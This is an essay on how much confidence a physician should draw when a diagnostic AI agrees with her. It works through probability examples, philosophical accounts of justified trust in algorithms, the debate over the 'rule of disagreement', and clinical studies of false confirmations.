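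Matches can also help her judge how well she is reading. Suppose that at the end of a night shift she thinks she is equally likely to be reading well, with 95 per cent accuracy, or to be too tired to do better than chance. The algorithm would match her answer 86 per cent of the time in the first case and 50 per cent in the second. One match raises the probability that she is reading well from 0.50 to about 0.63, and nine matches in ten films would raise it to about 0.97. This gives her a reason to trust her next reading, even of a film that the algorithm has not processed.

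But she shouldn't use this discovery to raise her confidence in the matched conclusion a second time. Before the match, her chance of being right was 0.725, the average of 0.95 and 0.50. The match raises it to 0.960, which already allows for the possibility that she is reading well. If she first raised her estimate of her own reliability because of the match, and then counted the match in favour of her conclusion, she would reach 0.970 by using the same evidence twice.

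### When the belief still rests on the hunch

The physician with the hunch may instead glance at the output, feel pleased, and go on believing the patient has pneumonia for the same reason as before. She is then like the football coach who expected a win out of wishful thinking. Both have good grounds available for their belief, which philosophers call propositional justification, but they lack doxastic justification because they don't hold the belief on those grounds.

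One way to find out which grounds she is using is to remove one. Suppose a technician tells her that the algorithm had processed another patient's film. If her confidence falls, the output was probably one of her grounds. If it stays the same, the output probably wasn't, although she could be stubborn enough about her hunch to stay confident even if it was. Asking whether she would have believed the patient had pneumonia without the output is less useful. She would have, since the hunch came first, but people can acquire a better ground for a belief they already hold.

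Over 1,000 films, the algorithm will agree with about 500 of her hunches, of which 450 are right. Only 50 of the other 500 are right. If her beliefs rest on her hunches alone, she will hold all 1,000 equally firmly. A process reliabilist would say that her way of forming beliefs is right half the time, and that the 450 correct conclusions the algorithm agreed with are no better justified than the rest.

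### Should the output replace her own reasons?

If an algorithm is much more reliable than the physician, perhaps she should set her own reasons aside even when they are good. Lange calls this view AI preemptionism and traces it to Linda Zagzebski's account of human authority. On this view, when a system is in a much better position than the user to find the truth in some domain, and the user correctly recognises this, its output should replace the user's own reasons for and against the conclusion.

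The main argument for the view is that if the system has been right more often than the user, any compromise between its answer and hers risks making her right less often. On this view, when the two answers agree, she should be exactly as confident as if she had read the output without first forming an opinion.

The argument is sound about which answer to give. Suppose the physician is right on 80 per cent of films and the algorithm on 90 per cent, with independent errors. In 1,000 films they disagree on 260, and the algorithm is right on 180 of those. Her best option is to give the algorithm's answer every time, which makes her right on 900 of the 1,000.

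But following the argument would give her the wrong level of confidence. She would be 90 per cent confident about every film, although the algorithm is right in 97 per cent of the matches and only 69 per cent of the mismatches. Suppose she orders a CT scan whenever the chance of error is above 20 per cent. As a preemptionist she would never order one. If she took her own reading into account, she would order scans for the 260 mismatches and catch 80 of the algorithm's 100 errors.

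Lange also objects that an authority can lack information that the user has. Users may assume that a system with an impressive record has already taken their reasons into account, so a physician might disregard a blood test that the algorithm never received. Another of Lange's objections is that people can become stuck with a bad authority. This happens more easily with an AI system, which doesn't show the hesitation or self-doubt that might make someone suspicious of a human expert.

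A preemptionist could reply that a system with serious gaps or hidden faults is not a real authority. That doesn't address Lange's remaining objection that the user gives up reasons she understands and may receive only a bare output in exchange. This exchange is especially unattractive after a match, because the physician already has the answer, whereas deferring after a disagreement may at least give her a more accurate one.

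Lange's alternative is a total evidence view, on which the output is one reason among others. The user defers to the system by default, but she should withhold or reconsider deference if the question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system, if evidence suggests bias or recurring errors, if a comparably reliable person or system gives a different answer, or if she has independent reasons that the output plausibly does not reflect.

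This last step leaves it unclear what the view implies about agreement. If deferring means just adopting the output, the physician's careful reading again adds nothing in ordinary cases. But if the output is a contributory reason in Lange's sense, the physician's reading should still count, and a match can justify more confidence than either the output or the reading alone. The second interpretation fits the probabilities better. It also gives the right result for the hunch, since adding a worthless reason to the output leaves the probability at 0.9.

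The condition about independent reasons must also take account of which way those reasons point. A blood test result that the algorithm never received is a reason to reconsider if it points away from pneumonia, but just further support if it points towards it.

On the total evidence view, physicians must keep reading films themselves, and Lange counts this as an advantage because it keeps them from losing their skills. Those skills also affect how strongly a match supports their conclusions. If our physician deferred to the algorithm for so long that her readings became no better than coin tosses, a match would leave her with a 90 per cent chance of being right instead of 97.

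### Trusting the algorithm because it agrees

The physician needs some reason to think that the algorithm is reliable, whether its output replaces her own reasons or adds to them. Suppose she has seen no test results but notices that the algorithm keeps agreeing with her. She infers that it must be good, because she is usually right. When it agrees with her about a difficult film, she becomes more confident in her conclusion because she believes the algorithm is good.

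Part of this reasoning is legitimate, as a model that Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann published in 2003 makes clear. In the model, a source is either reliable, in which case its reports are always true, or unreliable, in which case it gives a particular report with a fixed probability *g*, whatever the truth is. Let *c* be the physician's confidence in her conclusion before the match, and *t* the probability she gives to the source being reliable. After a match,

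trust in the source = *ct* / (*ct* + *g*(1 − *t*))

confidence in the conclusion = *c*(*t* + *g*(1 − *t*)) / (*ct* + *g*(1 − *t*))

The denominator is the probability of a match, which occurs if the source is reliable and her conclusion is true, or if the source is unreliable and happens to give the same answer. If *c* is 0.8 and both *t* and *g* are 0.5, a match raises her trust in the source from 0.50 to about 0.62 and her confidence in her conclusion from 0.80 to about 0.92.

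A match raises trust only if *c* is greater than *g*, meaning that a reliable source was more likely than an unreliable one to give that report. Suppose she is 80 per cent sure that a patient does not have pneumonia (*c* = 0.80), and an unreliable program would output "no pneumonia" 95 per cent of the time (*g* = 0.95). A match then lowers her trust in the program from 0.50 to about 0.46, but raises her confidence in the conclusion from 0.80 to about 0.89.

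*Partial source dependence and reliability revision* (Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch, 2018) tested the model on 100 people. Participants first rated the likelihood that Norway's salmon population would grow, at 0.77 on average, and then read that three biologists had each predicted growth. Their average trust in the first biologist was 0.73 before any prediction and 0.78 after all three, but the difference was not statistically significant. Predictions that matched what participants already expected therefore did little to raise trust, at least in experts they already trusted.

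The reasoning becomes circular if the physician uses the same match again. She now has a trust of 0.62 in the algorithm and a confidence of 0.92 in her conclusion, and she might reason that a match between a more trustworthy algorithm and a more probable conclusion deserves even more weight. Putting these figures into the formulas raises her trust to 0.75 and her confidence to 0.98, and repeating the calculation raises them to 0.85 and 0.997. She has gone from 80 per cent confidence to near certainty by counting a single match three times, with no new evidence since the first calculation.

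Philosophers call a purer form of this mistake bootstrapping. In an example from Jonathan Vogel, a driver called Roxanne sees that her petrol gauge reads "full" and concludes that the tank is full. She then notes that the gauge was right this time. After doing this many times, she concludes that the gauge is reliable, though she has never checked the tank. Vogel used the example against reliabilism. If the gauge is reliable, her beliefs about the tank come from a reliable process, so a reliabilist seems forced to accept her conclusion about the gauge too.

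A physician who changes her reading to fit the output, and then counts the match as evidence that the algorithm is reliable, is in Roxanne's position, because no film could have produced a mismatch. If she instead reads each film independently, the output could have differed from her reading, so a match is some evidence that the algorithm is reliable, provided she has reason to think her own readings are.

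If she doesn't know her own reliability, counting matches cannot tell her the algorithm's. When she is right with probability *p*, the algorithm is right with probability *r*, and their errors are independent, they agree on a yes-or-no question with probability *pr* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*). Very different pairs of readers can have the same rate of agreement:

| Physician right | Algorithm right | They agree |
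|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 74% |
| 90% | 80% | 74% |
| 20% | 10% | 74% |

In the last row, both are wrong about most films, yet their agreement would seem as reassuring as in the first row. Few physicians are wrong 80 per cent of the time overall, but one could easily be wrong that often about an unusual kind of film.

### Evidence from outside the circle

The physician can avoid this circularity by checking some of the answers against a source independent of both her and the algorithm. Suppose CT scans settle the diagnosis for a few of the films. If the algorithm's output was right for the first two, that result is 81 times as likely under the first row of the table as under the last. But she would need several dozen scans to decide whether she or the algorithm is the better reader.

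Once she has an outside estimate of her own reliability, she can use her matches with the algorithm to estimate its reliability. If she is right about 80 per cent of films on a yes-or-no question, the algorithm agrees with her about 74 per cent of them, and their errors are independent, then the algorithm is right about 90 per cent. She can also sometimes tell that their errors are not independent. If they were, agreement could not exceed 80 per cent, because even a perfect algorithm would disagree with her whenever she was wrong. If the algorithm agrees with her about 90 per cent of films, the two must share some errors.

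Doctors are not always a suitable outside check. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) discusses Watson for Oncology, an IBM system for diagnosing and treating cancer. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or closely matched the best diagnoses of local clinicians. Durán suggests that an algorithm may be reliable in one setting and not in another. That is plausible, but we would need evidence about the patients, not just the mismatches, to tell whether Watson or the clinicians were wrong.

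### Reliability without looking inside

Durán defends computational reliabilism, a general account of where such outside evidence can come from. It holds that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, meaning it tends to produce true outputs. People judge its reliability by looking at how others specified, built, tested, used and maintained it. They do not have to trace how it reached a given output.

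Durán compares this to trusting a microscope. Scientists rely on the laws of optics used in its construction, the skill of its user, and a community able to accept or reject an observation. The corresponding indicators for an algorithm include its technical performance, such as its accuracy and how well it performs on unfamiliar data, whether it incorporates sound scientific knowledge, and whether other researchers have tested it, debated it and reproduced its results. Durán also counts past failures, such as those of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose poorly tested software led to radiation overdoses.

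None of these indicators depends on whether the algorithm agrees with the physician about the film in front of her, so they can give her a reason to trust the algorithm without circularity. Durán thinks that explaining an output by the functions that produced it would be circular in a different way. If a heat map highlights the left lung, the physician learns which part of the film influenced the output, but not whether outputs produced in this way are usually true.

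High accuracy on a test set isn't enough to make an algorithm reliable in Durán's sense. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a classifier on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from other people by their faces, and reported an AUROC of 0.954. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, so the original result was not simply an artefact of the training method. Durán still denies that the output would justify anyone in believing that a person is a criminal. Criminality depends on laws and social conditions, and Wu and Zhang had not connected these with the shape of a face. A detective who already suspected a man because of his looks would gain no justification from the classifier's agreement.

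Computational reliabilism needs a basing condition to handle cases of agreement. Schmidt and Blatt quote the original definition, by Durán and Nico Formanek, which requires a person's belief to "result from" the reliable process. The physician who ignores the output and keeps believing her hunch fails that condition. But Durán's newer definition mentions only the reliability of the algorithm that produced the output. Taken literally, it implies that her belief is justified even though the output played no part in it.

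The newer definition also requires the algorithm to be reliable for a belief to be justified. This requirement makes sense for someone who has only the output to go on, but a physician who has read the film well can be justified in believing the same conclusion even if the algorithm is worthless.

### What the person must be able to show

Schmidt and Blatt accept much of computational reliabilism but argue that it evaluates the wrong thing. A belief depends on how someone interprets an algorithm's output as well as on the algorithm itself, and people interpret outputs differently. If a robot's screen displays "door, 100%", an inexperienced user may take the matter as settled, while someone who knows the system's limitations will be more cautious. The same output can therefore be part of a reliable process for one person and an unreliable one for another.

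Their main example is a rescue robot with an automatic radiation map. The map currently detects radiation from solid objects, so it can miss other contamination. Suppose a police officer expects a laboratory to be safe, and the map shows no radiation. An officer who knows the map's limits will not treat this match as evidence that the air is clean, but one who doesn't may walk into danger with more confidence, even though the map worked as designed.

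For Schmidt and Blatt, anyone who acts on an output needs stronger reasons when the stakes are higher, and the process must be more reliable. Their example is someone who remembers that a bank opens on Saturdays. That memory may be good enough if a mistake would mean a small fine, but not if it would be disastrous.

A physician cannot examine a program's design between patients. Schmidt and Blatt propose that independent certifiers do most of this examination. Developers would give them a "construction model", which lists the system's main components and design choices, the problems the developers foresee and what they have done about them. The certifiers would also examine how users work with the system. The physician could then rely on their certificate, as long as she understood which patients and uses it covered.

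In *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, Duede (2022) questions whether a good record is enough to justify trust in deep learning, the method behind most modern image classifiers. Developers can train many models that score equally well on test data but behave differently in use. Kinds of case that are rare in the test data may be more common in practice. Developers cannot tell from a model's weights where it will fail.

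People trust many things they do not fully understand, but Duede argues that the usual reasons for doing so do not apply to trained classifiers. Early astronomers could not explain how their telescopes magnified, but a physical process connected the image with the sky. Scientists can trust a computer simulation because they know the equations and methods behind it. A physicist may accept a theorem on a mathematician's word, but only because some mathematician has checked the proof. A trained classifier has no comparable causal connection with the world, no principles that people can inspect, and no reasoning that another expert can evaluate.

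If a colleague agrees with a physician's diagnosis of pneumonia, she can ask him why, and may discover that he was looking at the wrong film. If an algorithm's output matches her diagnosis, she can't examine the reasons for it in the same way, so she depends more on earlier tests of the algorithm.

Duede does not conclude that trust in deep learning is unjustified, since scientists have used it so successfully, and expects new ways of experimenting on models to provide a different kind of justification. The argument against relying on track records is strongest for unusual films, or for a hospital unlike those where the algorithm was tested. If a hospital has tested the algorithm on a large random sample of its own recent patients, the results are good evidence about an ordinary patient who arrives the following week.

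### The record of the person and the algorithm together

In January 2026 Ferrario and colleagues proposed the joint record of the person and the AI as a further indicator of reliability. They treat a history of complementarity, in which the person assisted by the AI makes fewer errors than either would alone, as evidence that the joint process is reliable. Their account is mainly for third parties. For example, a patient would be justified in believing a diagnosis if a reliable interaction between physician and algorithm had produced it.

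Ferrario and colleagues acknowledge that complementarity is an imperfect indicator of reliability. A reliable process may not show it, because no team can beat a perfect algorithm, and two very poor readers can achieve it by being slightly less poor together. Complementarity also seems to be uncommon. Ferrario and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 100 studies in which people working with AI often did better than people alone but did not, on average, beat whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

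The proposal makes sense for the process as a whole, but it is limited when the two parties agree. People rarely change an answer that a second party has confirmed, so on a yes-or-no question a team can beat its better member only by resolving disagreements well. We can therefore learn little from the team's success about the cases where its members agree.

Suppose the physician and the algorithm are both wrong on 80 films in 1,000, she alone is wrong on another 120, and the algorithm alone is wrong on another 20. Their reliabilities are still 80 and 90 per cent. If they resolve every disagreement correctly, the team is right about 920 films and achieves complementarity. But all 80 of its remaining errors are false confirmations, and only about 91 per cent of its matches are right, compared with 97 per cent if the errors had been independent. If the physician tells a patient that the computer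 agreed with her, the patient would learn more from how often their matches are right than from how often the team is right overall.

### Two physicians with the same experiences

The accounts differ most clearly when two people have the same evidence but only one has a sound algorithm. Dr Ahmed and Dr Berg work at different hospitals, and each diagnoses 80 per cent of films correctly. Each has read a convincing report that their hospital's new program is 90 per cent reliable. On the program's first morning, each concludes "pneumonia" from a similar film, sees the output "pneumonia", and becomes 97 per cent confident for the same reasons.

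Ahmed's program responds to signs of fluid in the lungs and is as reliable as the report stated. Berg's program responds to whether the patient was lying down, which predicted pneumonia at the hospital that supplied the test films but does not at Berg's hospital. After a match, conclusions like Ahmed's are right 97 per cent of the time, while conclusions like Berg's are still right 80 per cent of the time.

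By Durán's definition, Ahmed is justified in believing the output but Berg is not. Berg may still be justified in believing the conclusion based on the film, but only with the confidence that the reading supports. A process reliabilist would usually agree, although the verdict depends on how we describe the process. "Believing this program at this hospital" is unreliable in Berg's case, but "believing programs that have good test reports", which both Berg and Ahmed did, may be reliable.

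An internalist would say that they are equally justified, because both could discover the same things by reflection. This is a version of the new evil demon problem for reliabilism. If a demon fed someone false experiences exactly like ours, their senses would be unreliable, but they would seem as reasonable in trusting their senses as we are in trusting ours.

Schmidt and Blatt's position allows us to say that Ahmed and Berg made equally responsible assessments, because they have the same reasons for trusting their programs. But only Ahmed's assessment is correct, and only Ahmed's added confidence is externally justified, because it comes from a reliable process. Lange's view also distinguishes the two cases. Berg is mistaken in thinking the program superior, so it is not an authority at that hospital, even though none of the evidence Berg has seen is a reason not to defer to it.

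Duede's argument counts against both Ahmed and Berg if the report contained only a test score. A report showing which features affected the output would have given Ahmed a better reason for trust and Berg a reason for doubt, so their experiences would no longer have been the same.

The divided answer seems the most useful one. It would be unfair to call Berg unreasonable for trusting a convincing report, but a colleague deciding whether to operate on Berg's patient needs the figure of 80 per cent. The two physicians' experiences will also soon differ, because Berg's program will agree with Berg only about half the time. If Berg notices this and ignores it, the added confidence is no longer reasonable on any of these views.

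### Who is to blame for an error

Suppose both patients turn out to have a tumour. Ahmed's error was one of the 20 false confirmations we should expect in 1,000 films even when everything works properly, and it may be nobody's fault. Berg acted as Ahmed did, so it is hard to blame Berg more. The developers may be to blame for testing the program at only one hospital, or Berg's hospital for introducing it without a local test.

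Dr Costa uses the same sound program as Ahmed but has never seen any evidence that it works. The program agrees with her, she becomes 97 per cent confident, and the patient does have pneumonia. She has been careless in a way that Berg was not, and she would have relied on Berg's program in the same way. A simple reliabilist might still count her conclusion as justified, because conclusions like hers are right 97 per cent of the time.

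Smart and colleagues argue that reliability can justify a belief epistemically without morally justifying what people do with it. When a decision could seriously harm someone, that person must be able to contest it, and identifiable people must be answerable for it. A reliable but opaque program provides neither safeguard. For example, a prisoner cannot give a risk-scoring program new information about extenuating circumstances. Smart and colleagues therefore want procedures for challenging such programs' outputs and holding their designers and users to account.

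A reliabilist can accept this, because it concerns decisions more than beliefs. Ahmed may be justified in believing that a patient has pneumonia and still owe the patient an explanation and a chance to object before treatment. Agreement can make objecting harder, since the patient must dispute both the doctor's judgement and the program's output. If the patient mentions a symptom that neither the judgement nor the output took into account, Ahmed should reassess the case with that information and not dismiss it because the program agreed.

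## Whether agreement settles the matter: the debate on AI second opinions in medicine

When an algorithm's output matches a physician's diagnosis, she has to decide whether to stop there or ask someone else. A hospital needs a general policy because she cannot estimate *s* and *f* afresh for every film. Since 2021, philosophers and medical researchers have argued about what that policy should be, largely in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*.

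### The rule of disagreement

Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, proposed the "rule of disagreement". Under this rule, a physician must ask a second physician for an opinion if an AI system's diagnosis contradicts her initial one, but doesn't have to do anything more if it agrees.

Kempt and Nagel's argument starts from second opinions between people. A patient may ask for one, a physician may consult a colleague, or an institution may require one, as German breast cancer screening does. Kempt and Nagel treat the two physicians as peers, equally well placed to judge the evidence. A peer's contrary opinion should make the physician less confident, and she may not dismiss it without a reason. But she can discuss it with her colleague, who might point out that what she took for pneumonia is an old scar, or she might tell him about a fever he hadn't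 known of.

She can't have this discussion with an AI system, because it doesn't respond to her reasons or give its own as a colleague would. If its output contradicts her diagnosis, she must either adopt a diagnosis she cannot explain or reject one without being able to say what is wrong with it. Kempt and Nagel think that nobody could properly take responsibility for either choice. They compare this to a case where a colleague gives a contrary opinion and dies before anyone can discuss it with him. However good his record was, they would not let the physician simply adopt his diagnosis, because he can no longer answer for it.

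On their view, agreement raises none of these problems. There is no conflict to resolve, so it doesn't matter that the system cannot defend its answer. They hold that a physician is ordinarily justified in her diagnosis when another physician reaches the same one, even if it later proves wrong. An AI system can take the other physician's place because it serves only as confirming evidence, like any other reliable tool.

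The rule works only if the physician makes her own diagnosis first. Kempt and Nagel's main reason is that, as a professional, she must be able to justify the final diagnosis, and a system that gives no reasons cannot supply that justification. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, a short summary for the journal's blog, they add that a physician who saw the output first could work backwards to a diagnosis that fitted it. They suggest a system that gives its output only after she has made her diagnosis. As we saw with influence, this order also keeps *f* down, so the rule has a better statistical basis than Kempt and Nagel claim.

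Kempt and Nagel admit that if a physician must always diagnose first, AI cannot relieve a shortage of physicians, and its speed saves her little time. They make an exception for places with no doctor, where they think the need for some diagnosis outweighs worries about responsibility.

### Whether each agreement needs its own justification

Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, replied that agreement needs as much justification as disagreement does. A physician who asks for a second opinion should already be able to explain why she was unsure and why she chose that colleague. If the colleague agrees, she should also find out why, because he may have used a different rule of thumb, had other reasons, or reached the same answer by coincidence. Jongsma and Sand accept that agreement may justify more confidence in general, but they think each case needs its own justification.

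Since most medical AI is opaque, a physician usually cannot find out why its output matches her judgement. Jongsma and Sand think this matters less when link uncertainty is low, as with a program that detects skin cancer from a mole's appearance. But she must always be able to say why she counts the output as confirmation. They conclude that if disagreement requires a second physician, agreement must require one too. Diagnosis would then take longer than it did without AI, which they present as a reason to reject the rule.

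In another reply, Benjamin Lang questioned whether physicians who request second opinions really exchange reasons. If they often don't, both sides are comparing AI with an idealised colleague. A radiologist may ask a colleague to glance at a film, hear "pneumonia" and go back to work without asking why. Kempt and Nagel note that such informal consultations are part of everyday clinical life. If a physician may gain confidence from a colleague's bare answer, it would be odd to forbid her to gain it from a well-tested program's. Still, she could ask the colleague for his reasons if the case became difficult.

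Jongsma and Sand are right that agreement with an algorithm does not by itself justify a physician's conclusion. The physician also needs grounds for thinking that such agreement is usually right in cases like this one. Those grounds can be general, such as the hospital's record of how often conclusions have proved right when physician and algorithm agreed. If justification always required insight into the other party's reasons, much of what physicians believe on the strength of laboratory tests would be unjustified too.

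Disagreements can deserve more checking than agreements. In the example with independent errors, the physician is right in 97 per cent of matches and 31 per cent of mismatches, so a hospital with one spare radiologist should have that person review the mismatches. The rule of disagreement therefore makes sense as a way to allocate effort, provided physicians really are right in so many matches, but Kempt and Nagel gave no evidence on how often they are.

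### False confirmation in two experiments

Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI and XAI Second Opinion* that Kempt and Nagel's dispute with their critics depends on how often the physician and the AI are both wrong. Rikard Rosenbacke, then a doctoral student at Copenhagen Business School, set out to measure how often this happens.

Rosenbacke (2025) reports the first experiment in *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration*. Eleven physicians from three Swedish hospitals assessed young children's risk of recurrent ear infections, using records from an earlier vaccine trial. They first gave their own answer, then saw an AI's answer, and then an explanation of it. They could revise their answer after each step and thought aloud throughout. They made 330 judgements in all. Rosenbacke had arranged for the AI to be wrong 40 per cent of the time.

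The physicians were right 50 per cent of the time working alone, 53 per cent with the AI's answer, and 57 per cent with its answer and an explanation. The physician and the AI were both wrong in 26 per cent of cases, and hardly any physician changed a wrong answer when the AI had given the same one. Rosenbacke reports that these cases made up over two-thirds of all errors. The other figures imply a share of 55 to 60 per cent, since 43 to 47 per cent of assisted answers were wrong.

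If the physician and the program were both wrong in 26 per cent of cases, they were both right in 36 per cent, so about 42 per cent of the matches were false confirmations. A match raised the probability that the physician was right from 0.50 to only about 0.58. A hospital is unlikely to buy a program that is wrong 40 per cent of the time, so the experiment is better evidence that physicians rarely question a match than of how often matches are wrong in practice.

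Rosenbacke and two colleagues then reanalysed a larger experiment by Chanda and colleagues, in which 109 clinicians made 4,512 diagnoses of skin lesions as either melanoma (a dangerous cancer) or a harmless mole. This AI was right about 80 per cent of the time. The clinicians diagnosed the lesions first on their own, then with the AI's answer, and then with its answer and an explanation. Rosenbacke's team counted false confirmations and two other kinds of error. In a "false conflict" error, the clinician abandoned a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one. In a "true conflict" error, the clinician rejected the AI's correct diagnosis and kept a wrong one.

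Three members of the original team replied that these categories gave an incomplete picture. Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024), in *Reply to*, their critics, added a fourth error, in which both parties start out right and the clinician then switches to a wrong diagnosis. They also added the four corresponding ways of ending up right. A later study of an AI tool for lung cancer, *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, used the same eight categories. Wies and colleagues published counts for the 1,508 diagnoses that clinicians made with explanations:

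| Before seeing the AI's answer | Cases | Clinician right in the end | Clinician wrong in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 853 | 795 | 58 |
| Both wrong | 150 | 19 | 131 |
| Only the AI right | 359 | 199 | 160 |
| Only the clinician right | 146 | 82 | 64 |

The clinicians' initial diagnoses matched the AI's in 1,003 cases, and in 150 of those, or 15 per cent, the shared diagnosis was wrong. A match raised the probability that the clinician was right from 0.66 to 0.85.

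The extra categories show that clinicians moved away from a match in 77 cases. They corrected 19 false confirmations this way but abandoned 58 correct diagnoses, so they would have done better to keep every match. The reasons for these changes are unclear. At least two weeks passed before a clinician saw the same lesion again, and people who read the same image twice do not always give the same answer, so some of the 77 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI.

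Wies and colleagues also state that the clinicians' errors were independent of the AI's, because the clinicians made their first diagnoses without AI advice. Their counts contradict this. The AI was wrong in 29 per cent of the cases that the clinicians got wrong and in 15 per cent of those they got right. If the errors had been independent, there would have been about 100 shared errors rather than 150. Hiding the AI's answer prevented it from influencing the clinicians, but some lesions were probably hard for both.

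Rosenbacke and colleagues also ran simulations, and the abstract of their article states that false confirmations decrease diagnostic accuracy "to between 5% and 30%". Taken literally, this means that physicians with AI did worse than chance on yes-or-no questions. Rosenbacke writes elsewhere in the thesis that such errors can reduce accuracy *by* up to 30 percentage points, which is much more plausible. Even this loss must be relative to a process that would have caught the errors. A false confirmation cannot make a physician less accurate than she was alone, because her diagnosis was wrong before the AI matched it. It does harm by discouraging her from ordering a test or asking a colleague, which would have corrected the error.

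### Wrong agreements and their share of the errors

How far a physician should trust a match depends on the proportion of matches that are wrong. Rosenbacke's figure of over two-thirds is the proportion of all remaining errors that are false confirmations, which a hospital can use to see where its undetected mistakes are. The thesis uses this figure to argue that acting on a match is dangerous, but that depends on how often matches are wrong.

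Even when few matches are wrong, they can account for a large share of the remaining errors. In the example with reliabilities of 80 and 90 per cent and independent errors, 20 of the 740 matches in 1,000 films are wrong, or 2.7 per cent. Suppose a second physician helps to resolve the other 260 cases and gets 90 per cent of them right, leaving 26 errors. The matches then account for 20 of the 46 remaining errors, or about 43 per cent.

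When the algorithm instead repeats half of the physician's errors, 100 of the 900 matches, or 11 per cent, are wrong. Resolving 90 per cent of the 100 disagreements correctly leaves 10 more errors. The wrong matches then account for 100 of the 110 remaining errors, or 91 per cent.

The share of errors that are false confirmations also depends on how well people handle disagreements. If the second physician in the first example resolved every disagreement correctly, all the remaining errors would be false confirmations, although each match would be just as trustworthy as before. A hospital that gets better at resolving disagreements should expect this share to rise.

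Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, published counts from seven clinical studies that let us calculate both numbers. In each study, clinicians answered a question, saw a real or simulated AI's answer, and then gave a final answer. The next table compares four of these studies with the examples and Rosenbacke's two datasets. It treats every question as having two possible answers, as Campagner and colleagues do.

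| | Matches that were wrong | Final errors that were false confirmations |
|---|---|---|
| Example, independent errors | 2.7% | 43% |
| Example, shared errors | 11% | 91% |
| Spinal X-rays | 7% | 12% |
| Knee MRI scans | 8% | 23% |
| Melanoma | 15% | 32% |
| Videos of the bowel | 17% | 54% |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 29% | 60% |
| Children's ear infections | 42% | 55–60% |

The radiologists reading knee scans had three times as many wrong matches as in the example with independent errors, but those matches made up a much smaller share of their mistakes because they handled disagreements badly. When they disagreed with the AI, they ended up right only 49 per cent of the time, mostly because they kept their own answer when the AI's was better. Better training in when to follow the AI would have prevented more errors in that study than any review of the matches.

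For heart tracings, however, more than a quarter of the matches were wrong. A cardiologist following the rule of disagreement would have stopped looking in all of those cases. The rule's safety varies a great deal between tasks, and a hospital cannot tell from Kempt and Nagel's argument or Rosenbacke's two-thirds figure how safe the rule is for a given task.

False confirmations are sometimes easier to notice than Rosenbacke's interviews suggest. When the specialists who watched the bowel videos looked again, they corrected 245 of the 1,371 cases in which they and the AI had both been wrong. They also changed a right answer to a wrong one in 173 of the 6,637 cases in which both had been right, so they gained slightly overall. The radiologists who read the knee scans corrected 1 of 83 shared errors and changed 11 of 958 shared right answers to wrong ones. Nobody has explained the difference,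 so a hospital cannot count on its physicians to catch their own false confirmations.

### When a second person breaks the tie

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested a procedure they call the hybrid confirmation tree, which is very similar to the rule of disagreement. A person and an AI answer independently. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person answers without seeing the AI's output, and the majority wins. Kempt and Nagel expect the two physicians to discuss a disagreement, but the hybrid confirmation tree involves no discussion.

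If all three parties err independently, we can calculate how often the procedure is right. Let *p* be the reliability of each person and *r* that of the AI. The final answer is right if the first person and the AI are both right, or if only one of them is and the second person sides with that one:

*pr* + *p*(1 − *r*)*p* + (1 − *p*)*rp*

With *p* = 0.8 and *r* = 0.9, this comes to 0.72 + 0.064 + 0.144, or about 0.93. The procedure is more accurate than the AI alone, although the people are less accurate than the AI. Of the 72 errors in 1,000 films, 20 are false confirmations and 52 are disagreements that the second person resolved wrongly.

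Berger and colleagues compared the procedure with the usual arrangement, in which a person receives the AI's answer as advice and makes the final decision. They used ten existing datasets with over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting fake videos and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. They simulated the procedure by pairing people who had judged the same case without AI.

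The procedure was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. The gain was largest for people who were weak at the task (8 points) and smallest for the strongest (1.9 points). But people paired with a weak tie-breaker did slightly worse than they would have with AI advice.

Although the procedure was more accurate overall than people with AI advice, its advantage depended on the AI being right. It was 10.4 points more accurate when the AI was right, but 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. How people settle disagreements explains most of this difference. People who received advice that contradicted them tended to stick to their own answer, adopting the AI's only 34 per cent of the time when it was right and resisting it 80 per cent of the time when it was wrong. Tie-breakers, who had no answer of their own to defend, sided with the AI in 71 per cent of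 cases when it was right, but opposed it in only 47 per cent when it was wrong.

The procedure did better overall because the AIs were right 77 per cent of the time. If the gains and losses stayed the same size, the advantage would disappear once the AI was right in fewer than about 53 per cent of cases. That could easily happen for one group of patients while the hospital's average still looked good. If a program usually missed heart disease in women, the tie-breaker would side with it too often, and when it made the same mistake as the first physician, no tie-breaker would see the film.

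We can also estimate from the published averages how often matches were wrong. The AIs were wrong in 23 per cent of cases, and in 13 per cent of all cases the person was right and the AI wrong. Both were therefore wrong in about 10 per cent of cases and both right in about 56 per cent, so about 15 per cent of the matches that the procedure accepted were false confirmations. These made up more than two-fifths of the procedure's errors.

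This is the best evidence so far for accepting agreements, but it shows only that the whole procedure beats one alternative. A version that also reviewed some matches might do better still. The tie-breakers also didn't know that anyone had disagreed about the question they were answering. A senior radiologist who receives only disputed films, and knows that a colleague and a program disagreed about them, might read them more carefully or might simply guess which answer was the program's.

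The procedure also needed a second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the task. Whether that saves or adds work depends on what a hospital does now. If a third of cases need a tie-break, a screening programme where two radiologists already read every film avoids two-thirds of its second readings, while an emergency department where one physician normally decides alone has to add a second reading for a third of its patients.

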